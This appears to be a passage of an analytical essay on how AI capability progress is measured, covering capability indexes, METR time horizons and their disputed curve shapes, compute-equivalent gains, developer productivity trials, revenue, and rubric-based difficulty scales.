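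Comparing AI with people makes a single axis even harder to defend. Most people solve the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI almost perfectly but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability can't produce both patterns. In August 2026 a team rebuilt the ECI with four abilities per test-taker and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The team named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and legacy question answering. The best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on fluid intelligence they probably outscored only the average adults.

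Separate axes would show whether reasoning sped up while knowledge did not, but they require more data than anyone has. Results existed for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. To make the runs agree, the team had to assume that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything, and that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap between releases. The second assumption favours steady progress, so the results are weak evidence about changes of pace. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

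### School tests that stretch and shrink

Schools have faced the same problem for decades. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so testing companies give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and use them to put the tests on one scale. Psychometricians call this vertical scaling.

Whether the spread between pupils grows or shrinks as they get older depends on the method used to build the scale. Older methods showed it growing. In 1984 H. D. Hoover criticised scales built with IRT on which it shrank, which implied that weak pupils were catching up. In 1986 Wendy Yen addressed the question from an IRT perspective and discussed the criteria for choosing between such scales.

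The same pupils can produce both patterns. Suppose a weaker pupil scores 2, 3 and 4 in three successive years and a stronger one scores 4, 6 and 8. We can relabel these scores without changing their order.

| Scale | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 2 | Gap in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Logarithm of x | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 − 1/x | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The stronger pupil pulls ahead on the first scale, keeps the same lead on the second and loses ground on the third.

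In 2009, Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks examined how much this matters in practice. They used answers to individual questions on Colorado's state reading test from 2003 to 2006, following one group of pupils from grade 3 to grade 6 and another from grade 4 to grade 7. They built eight scales by combining two options for each of three decisions: which IRT model to use, how to link the grades, and how to estimate each pupil's ability. All eight were defensible by the standards of the field. Pupils' apparent growth depended on how much these decisions stretched or shrank the scale. In a companion study, the choice of scale hardly changed the order of the estimated school effects, but it did change the precision of the estimates.

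Briggs and Weeks had data on all of Colorado's pupils, who took tests designed to fit together. The ECI has far fewer test-takers, and different teams designed its benchmarks for different purposes. If the shape of growth depends on the method even in Colorado, we should expect the same for AI.

### Slope ratios in system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model to report its abilities and risks. Anthropic included a section on its "ECI capability trajectory" in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company wants to know whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, and it treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a sign of this.

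*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the card, describes Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the data and method.

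A range this wide is easy to get when one model dominates the later part. According to figures from Anthropic quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, the earlier trend, based on eight models, was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose the later line starts on the old trend and ends at Mythos Preview. The ratio of its slope to the old one is then 3.6 if the line covers two months, 1.9 if it covers six months, and 1.4 if it covers a year.

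In a passage that andsoitis posted on a forum, Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers who had no meaningful help from AI. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend. But it scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't count towards the frontier and couldn't change the ratio.

Later estimates used more models. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gives about 1.7 times. Globaia explains that METR's November figure of 1.9 was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace.

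According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% faster than that, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the choice of method changes METR's estimate by more than the estimate's confidence interval.

Besides using the index, METR interviewed staff and examined data on training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

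As a result, outsiders can't check the AECI as Lewis checked the ECI, by comparing the slopes of older and newer benchmarks. Anthropic could allow such a check without revealing how it trains models, by repeating the calculation with only the benchmarks it was using in October 2025. But most of its benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview, so a fixed set might measure little further progress.

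## Testing the shape of the curve

Even when analysts accept a scale as it stands, they can disagree about the shape of the curve that models follow on it. Using only METR's time horizons, different analysts have concluded that growth is exponential, faster than exponential, or already slowing down.

### From capability units to minutes

The straight line on the ECI and the steepening line in METR's hours show nearly the same trend on different scales. To convert capability C into minutes, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) to METR's data. Under this formula, the horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19 units. Since the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles 2.9 times a year, or once every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives around 5 months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about 4. The 95% interval for the slope,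 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to doubling times between 5.0 and 3.4 months. On the ECI, 0.19 units is about 4.5 points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling.

A steady rise in C therefore means exponential growth in minutes, as with Axis A and Axis B. The match for individual models is rougher:

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
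| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 4.9 min | 6.4 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7.0 min | 9.2 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 8.2 min | 18 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 137 min |

Small differences in capability, C, become large differences in time horizon when the horizon is measured in minutes. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the frontier to October 2028 and get a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is more than 11 times the lower end, but the two are only 0.66 units apart on the capability scale, which is a little over a year of progress.

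The total score on METR's suite is a third axis. Gregory Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the score, so progress follows nearly the same curve on this axis as on the logarithm of the horizon. But at that rate, a model that scores 70% would reach 100% after only five more doublings. The score must therefore plateau, even if models keep improving with a constant doubling time.

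### How long is a doubling?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives several doubling times, depending on the tasks and the period.

| Tasks | Models from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
| Without the single-step tasks | 2023 to 2025 | 172 days |
| Full suite | 2024 | 143 days |
| SWE-bench Verified | late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days |

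Part of the spread comes from the period covered, since growth sped up around 2024. The last row differs because its task lengths, for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. METR timed its own testers on four tasks from the annotators' shortest category. It had counted tasks in that category as 3.9 minutes long, but these four tasks took 33 minutes on average. On two tasks from the category of 1 to 4 hours, the annotators were about right.

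Those annotations stretch the lower end of the axis. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's own tasks, a factor of 6. On SWE-bench Verified it grew from 50 seconds to 51 minutes, a factor of 62. The error shrinks as tasks get longer, which makes progress look faster.

METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any one model's horizon, because if the suite happens to contain easy tasks of a certain length, all the models' horizons will be too long. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after that paper was published, doubling every three and a half months. The author also says that many readers think the measurements are more precise than they are.

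### Errors in minutes and errors in multiples

All these doubling times assume exponential growth. METR's original paper supports that assumption. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons with an R² of at least 0.96, and finds that linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. But the best-fitting curve depends on how we count errors.

METR estimates a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a curve predicts 1 minute for GPT-2, which is 30 times METR's estimate, and 260 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 10% too short. If we fit the curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, the miss on Opus 4.5 counts about 900 times as much as the miss on GPT-2, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. If we use the logarithm of the horizon instead, the miss on GPT-2 counts about 1,000 times as much as the miss on Opus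 4.5.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily this can reverse a conclusion. A user called Valentin2026 reported that a hyperbolic curve fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential one. If the horizon's growth rate stays constant, growth is exponential. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the horizon itself, the horizon follows

H = A / (t₁ − t),

which goes to infinity at the date t₁. Valentin2026 used a version with the denominator squared. Its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

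*Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* points out that Valentin2026 fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original, unlogged scale. When both curves were fitted to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also had the smaller error when both were fitted to logarithms. Valentin2026 accepted the correction. The same post also fitted two other curves, one that accelerates faster than an exponential and one that levels off. Both fitted about as well as the exponential, but their forecasts were very different.

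### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

In February 2026, a team from the Wharton School argued that growth was already slowing. Their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (ICML 2026), fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and finds that the inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, was in June 2025.

The team fitted this curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of minutes. The team concedes that this makes it unfair to compare the two errors, that it tested its models only on the data used to fit them, and that these models have more parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier.

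A look at growth rates reveals a bigger problem. A logistic S-curve with ceiling L and initial growth rate k has the growth rate

H′/H = k(1 − H/L).

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls from the start, reaching k/2 at the inflection point, where the horizon H is half its ceiling L. If the inflection came in June 2025, the doubling time should have lengthened for years and reached twice its original length by then. In METR's data, it got shorter. This mismatch can be missed when the curve is fitted in minutes, because the early horizons are so short that they have little effect on the fit.

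Later models have also exceeded the curve's ceiling. An S-curve that starts near zero levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, range from about 2¼ to 3 hours, so the ceiling should be roughly 4½ to 6 hours. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 16 for Claude Mythos. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone wouldn't rule out the curve, but even METR's lowest re-estimate for it, 7 hours 11 minutes, is above the ceiling.

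Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a chart of the S-curve with the next model added. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he lists the paper first among premature forecasts that a trend would flatten, followed by official projections for solar power and birth rates.

Progress in early 2026 was also ahead of the exponential trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, explains that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied an increase from about 5 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.5, to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which is not quite two doublings in a year. By February, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was already 1.3 doublings above that of Opus 4.5.

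The Wharton team proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of base capabilities and reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, so the results from early 2026 don't count against it. Later reports that models can finish tasks of about a working week do count against it, although the human completion times for most tasks of that length are only estimates. The flattening is built into the model, because the product of two quantities with ceilings must also have a ceiling. If researchers find a third source of improvement, as they found reasoning, that ceiling will rise. The team says that other factors matter and that the assumption that the factors multiply needs much more support.

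They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The next models' results contradicted their curve, but not their general point that such forecasts are fragile.

Alexander suggests instead that people who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, he gets a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. But his rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If we count the 2024 change of pace as such a change, the trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and the same calculation gives 50%.

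### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

An S-curve is almost exactly exponential while it is well below its ceiling. The examples below are an exponential that starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months, and two S-curves with the same early growth.

| Month | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 64 h | 256 h | 1,024 h |
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 60 h | 204 h | 506 h |
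| Ceiling of 100 hours | 1 h | 4 h | 14 h | 39 h | 72 h | 91 h |

At month 16 the lowest curve is only 14% below the exponential, a difference too small to detect with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. Doubling a distant ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged, so early data can't distinguish between the two ceilings. For this reason, METR considers it essentially impossible, in its original paper, to predict when or whether the horizon will plateau without evidence that it has begun to level off.

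Growth that is slightly faster than exponential is just as hard to detect. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examines a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach certain levels. One parameter, d, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

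In the simplest version, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4 months and d is 0.92, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.92) = 50 months. But the first four doublings take 14.2 months, compared with 16 if growth were exponential (d = 1). At that point the horizon is only about half a doubling ahead of the exponential curve, and the error in a single frontier model's estimated horizon can be larger than that.

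### Four shapes through the same results

The analyses so far have fitted curves to one horizon per model. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss uses the results on individual tasks instead. He fits the same two-parameter model as the ECI, but with each task as an item. He models difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In the same calculation, he fits a curve of ability against release date. Because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time, a straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially.

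He tried four curves. These are the average dates at which the 50% horizon would cross one month and 125 years, a level that some readers of the AI Futures forecasts associate with fully automated coding.

| Ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
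| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | |

The four curves fit about equally well. Moss compared them with a score that estimates how well each would predict results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Growing from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings, which would take nearly four years on the straight line and about two on the quadratic.

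Each interval is conditional on the assumed shape of the curve. If someone considers the straight line and the quadratic equally likely, the plausible range runs from mid-2028 to late 2033, wider than either interval. Moss says his intervals are also too narrow because he treated the human times as known exactly.

The power law can describe growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and the fit favours faster. This is evidence against a gradual lengthening of the doubling time so far, but not against a ceiling that models have yet to approach. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date he had set beforehand.

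Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss had used only the newer suite, and that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the straight line and a power law only slightly steeper. When Moss added the older models, the gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points. None of the smooth curves fit the change of pace between the older and newer models well.

They also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. Some tasks are far harder than average, and these reduce the overall success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for the average task but 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had reported 15 minutes. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already reflects the mixture of easy and hard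 tasks. Barry's own Bayesian model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's are so short because Moss included tasks whose lengths are only estimates, which makes difficulty seem to vary more than it does.

Estimates of today's level differ by a factor of 20 or more, but this has a modest effect on the forecast. With the straight line, switching from the average task to a random one delays the 125-year crossing at 80% success by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic brings the same crossing forward by almost three years for the average task and by more than three and a half years for a random one.

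### The missing long tasks

Better data would help most at the long end of the suite, where the curves begin to separate but METR has the fewest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between 1 and 4 hours in the original suite, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025. A commenter replied that the exponential trend is also supported by the preceding six years and by similar trends in other datasets. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help show whether the latest models are above or below it. Barry recalled that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks while being timed.

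Errors at the edge of the suite can also change the shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the human times could reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Suppose the frontier horizon seems to grow eightfold in a year, doubling every 4 months, but only the final estimate is inflated. Reducing that estimate by 30% lengthens the doubling time to 4.8 months, while a 60% reduction lengthens it to just over 7 months and removes the apparent speed-up over METR's long-run trend.

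### An infinite horizon relative to people

METR measures a model's time horizon using the same success rate, such as 50%, for every task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, and the curve fitted to their results puts their chance of success on a 16-hour task at 22%. The post therefore defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than those testers.

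For both people and models, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length increases. The new horizon is where the two lines cross:

log t = (α − α_h) / (β_h − β).

Here α and β are the intercept and slope of the model's line, and α_h and β_h are those of the human line. GPT-5's line starts above the human line but falls more steeply, and the two lines meet at about 4.5 hours. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon where the lines meet doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

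If a model's slope catches up with the human slope, the denominator becomes zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The post argues that a hyperbola is therefore the natural curve. A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gave the hyperbola a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. In the same comparison for METR's own horizon, the exponential had a slightly higher weight, 0.55 against 0.45. The post warns that these weights are sensitive to the choice of models.

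The result for Opus 4.5 then seemed to confirm the argument. Its log-odds of success fall by 0.40 with each doubling of task length, and the testers' fall by 0.38, so the two lines are almost parallel. They cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 840,000 years, the predicted success rate on both curves is about five in a million. The crossing point is very sensitive to the slope. If Opus 4.5's log-odds fell by 0.42 per doubling instead, with the same 50% horizon, the lines would cross at about 16 years.

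The result also depends on how well the human testers performed. METR considers their success rates a weak standard because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If they had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. The same change would delay the post's forecast for when models would beat the testers at every task length by only three months, from September to December 2026. But that forecast relies on the hyperbola, and a commenter objected that the slopes of earlier models show no consistent trend towards the human slope.

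Comparing models with people is reasonable, since nobody should require a machine to succeed at a rate that no person achieves, but the comparison doesn't show explosive growth in capability. As two nearly parallel lines become parallel, their crossing point moves towards infinity even though their slopes barely change. If we plotted the difference between the slopes instead, the same models would move only slightly and unevenly towards zero.

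### What a change of axis does to these curves

Several of the disputed features exist on only some axes. Plotted in minutes, the S-curve gets steeper and then flattens, but on a logarithmic axis it flattens from the start and has no inflection point. An infinite horizon can also disappear if we replace each horizon H with 1 − 1/H, because a hyperbola that rises to infinity then becomes a curve that reaches 1.

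Changing the axis doesn't change the date at which the horizon passes a given length, as long as the values stay in the same order. The S-curve is therefore wrong on every such axis, because some models exceeded its ceiling. Moss's crossing dates would also stay the same if we redrew his curves on the new axis.

Analysts usually draw the simplest curve on whichever axis they are using, so the choice of axis affects the dates they forecast. METR originally estimated time horizons of 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November. A straight line through these two estimates reaches a working month of 167 hours in 2057 if the axis is in minutes, and in January 2028 if it is logarithmic.

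We can test such lines against later models. For February 2026, the line fitted to minutes predicted a horizon of about 6 hours, and the line fitted to logarithms predicted about 7. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so both were too low, though the logarithmic line was closer. One model with such a wide confidence interval is weak evidence, but METR's six-year trend also favors the logarithmic line. That is a good reason to forecast on the logarithmic axis, though not to treat every doubling as an equal gain in capability.

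## Measuring progress in compute, money and time

If the units of capability are in doubt, we can measure progress in bits, computing operations, dollars or months instead. These units have agreed definitions, so an analyst who uses them only has to explain how they relate to what AI systems can do.

### Prediction loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p in bits, or −ln p in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probability of ⅛ gives a loss of 3 bits, ¼ gives 2 bits and ½ gives 1 bit. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because real text is partly unpredictable.

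Losses also add, like the lengths of rods laid end to end. The loss on two passages is the loss on the first plus the loss on the second given the first. Loss on a fixed text is therefore a ratio scale, and it has a firmer basis than any scale fitted to benchmark scores.

But equal reductions in loss needn't be equally useful. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the final answer might be a single token. If a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 50%, the loss on the whole solution falls by ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model instead made each of the 1,000 tokens 0.4% more probable, which no user would notice. In Du and colleagues' results, the same reduction in loss raised benchmark accuracy much more in one part of the range than in another.

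Gregory Lewis compares loss to measures of human ability that have natural units, such as reaction time or the number of digits a person can repeat from memory. These measures correlate somewhat with intelligence. But most people can repeat about seven digits, and someone who trains until they can repeat hundreds doesn't become superintelligent.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Another approach measures improvements in training methods in terms of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which we would have to increase the old method's training compute to match the new method's performance.

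Ho and colleagues estimate this from the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations in training, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the method. Suppose the old method has quality b₀ and the new one b₁. To match a new model trained with compute F, the old method needs compute F′ such that

k ln F′ + b₀ = k ln F + b₁, so F′/F = e^((b₁ − b₀)/k).

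Their average estimate of k is 0.168, so doubling training compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

This figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models each.

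| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The full range therefore runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. When k is low, extra compute achieves little, so more of the progress must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their capability, they got a central estimate of 9 times a year.

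To define compute-equivalent gain, we only need to know when two models are equally capable. The capability scale C doesn't need equal units, because models with equal scores still have equal scores after any increasing transformation of C. The estimate is less robust, because Ho and colleagues fitted straight lines to C and assumed that k is the same at every scale. If new methods help more at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, no single factor describes the gain.

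Even a precise figure would measure progress in inputs. A method that needs a sixth of the compute adds 0.3 units of C in this formula, which doesn't make a model six times as capable. We still don't know whether 0.3 units is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. If each further sixfold increase in compute improved models less than the last, progress would be slowing even with a steady sixfold gain every year.

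### How much faster people work

Productivity trials measure how AI affects its users' work. If a job takes ten hours without AI and eight with it, the ratio of the second time to the first is 0.8, whether time is measured in hours or minutes.

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers provided 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%, so a survey of them would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

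METR began a follow-up that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial would show no saving. This bias is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful, so a series of such trials could show progress slowing when it isn't.

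Lewis points out that METR's time horizons grew from about one hour to about five while its productivity estimates went from roughly −20% to +20%. He suggests several ways to reconcile the two. Developers may have used the early gains to make their work more pleasant rather than to finish sooner. Or earlier models may already have been good enough to transform programming, but the tools and habits for using them took longer to develop.

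Faster coding also doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a project, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, the project still takes 76% as long as before, so a team can release only about 32% more software. If the developers use the saved time to write more code than anyone can review, the amount of code will grow much faster than the number of releases.

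### Prices, revenue and the case for money

A buyer's willingness to pay measures the value of an improvement directly. If a law firm would pay up to $200 a month for an old model and $300 for its successor, the upgrade is worth $100 a month to that firm. The price the firm pays also depends on competition. If a rival sells an equally good model for $50, the developer can hardly charge $300, even though its model is as capable as before.

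Revenue is easier to observe, but it combines prices with quantities. Imagine an AI company that sells translations and computer programs.

| | Translations | Price each | Programs | Price each | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | $1.00 | 10 | $10 | $200 |
| Year 2 | 400 | $0.10 | 20 | $10 | $240 |

Revenue grew by 20%. Output grew from $200 to $600 at Year 1 prices, a factor of 3, and from $110 to $240 at Year 2 prices, a factor of about 2.2. Economists call this an index number problem. It resembles the choice of tasks in a benchmark, because each set of prices weights the same work differently. The company might also have sold the same model in both years, in which case none of this growth came from better AI.

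Lewis still thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. Money is the natural unit of economic value, so these measures directly track what people use them to discuss. It's hard to say whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300, but it's obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter. He also argues that in most scenarios where AI transforms the world, it drastically changes the economy in the process.

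He acknowledges that the economic evidence conflicts too. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to detect. Some demand may come from subsidised prices, or from deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance each other. When a service gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Businesses also take time to adopt new tools, so this year's spending may reflect models from several years ago.

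Lewis's argument is persuasive if we want to know how much difference AI has made so far, but less so if we need a warning. A model that can carry out a dangerous cyberattack has that ability before anyone earns or loses money from it. Lizka Vaintrob similarly considers data on usage, economic impact and investment more meaningful than most benchmark scores, but slower to arrive and harder to measure.

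### Defining levels of difficulty in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to define a scale before testing any models on it. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features, such as length, that make a question harder without requiring more skill. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

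OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

A model's ability on one of the 18 scales is the level at which it solves half the questions, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than on that one. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the relevant questions for knowledge of natural science and has an ability of 4.3 on that scale. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This method avoids the problem with Benchmarks P, Q and R, where the number of tasks at each level determined the shape of the curve.

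A model's result also doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested, whereas its ECI score does. Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper that results based on comparing models can be unstable. They cite one study of language models that found three underlying abilities and another that found only one.

The ratings predict success well. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would solve. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The figures below are the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5.

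| Questions from | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage on new benchmarks is good evidence that the rubrics describe something general about difficulty, but not that the levels are equally far apart. The predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that test whether each rating is above or below some cutoff, so it would make almost exactly the same predictions if we relabelled levels 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

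Zhou and colleagues nevertheless intend the levels to form a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, or one in 10 at level 2 and one in 100 at level 3. Success is ten times rarer at each level than at the one below, so the levels are a logarithm of rarity, as Axis A is a logarithm of Axis B. People who can solve a level 6 question are 1,000 times rarer than people who can solve a level 3 question, and calling that "twice the demand" is only a convention.

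The rule also ties difficulty to a particular population. If more people studied chemistry, the same chemistry question would move down the scale. GPT-4o assigned levels by comparing questions with written descriptions, not by counting how many people could solve them. Zhou and colleagues concede that the ratings are ordinal, but defend treating them as more than ordinal, partly on the grounds that researchers commonly do so when a scale has at least five levels.

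Another problem is that few questions were rated 5 or higher. The best models in the study solved a good share of them, so some of the models' abilities came out above 5. These values depend on the fitted curve, which the researchers steered towards zero success at level 20. Charting later models would require harder levels, and Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+.

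Several uses of the ratings need only their order. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* highlights one from the *Nature* version, which is explaining why studies reach different conclusions about whether AI can reason. Their tests require very different levels of reasoning. *Scales++* (2025) uses such ratings to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a much larger test.

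### Questions that need only order and dates

Compute-equivalent gain works by holding capability fixed and measuring something else. Many other useful questions have the same form, or require only a ranking:

- How many months does one group of models trail another?
- When did a model first reach a fixed level on an unchanged test?
- Which milestones come first, and did forecasters predict their order?
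- How much has the cost of reaching a fixed level fallen?
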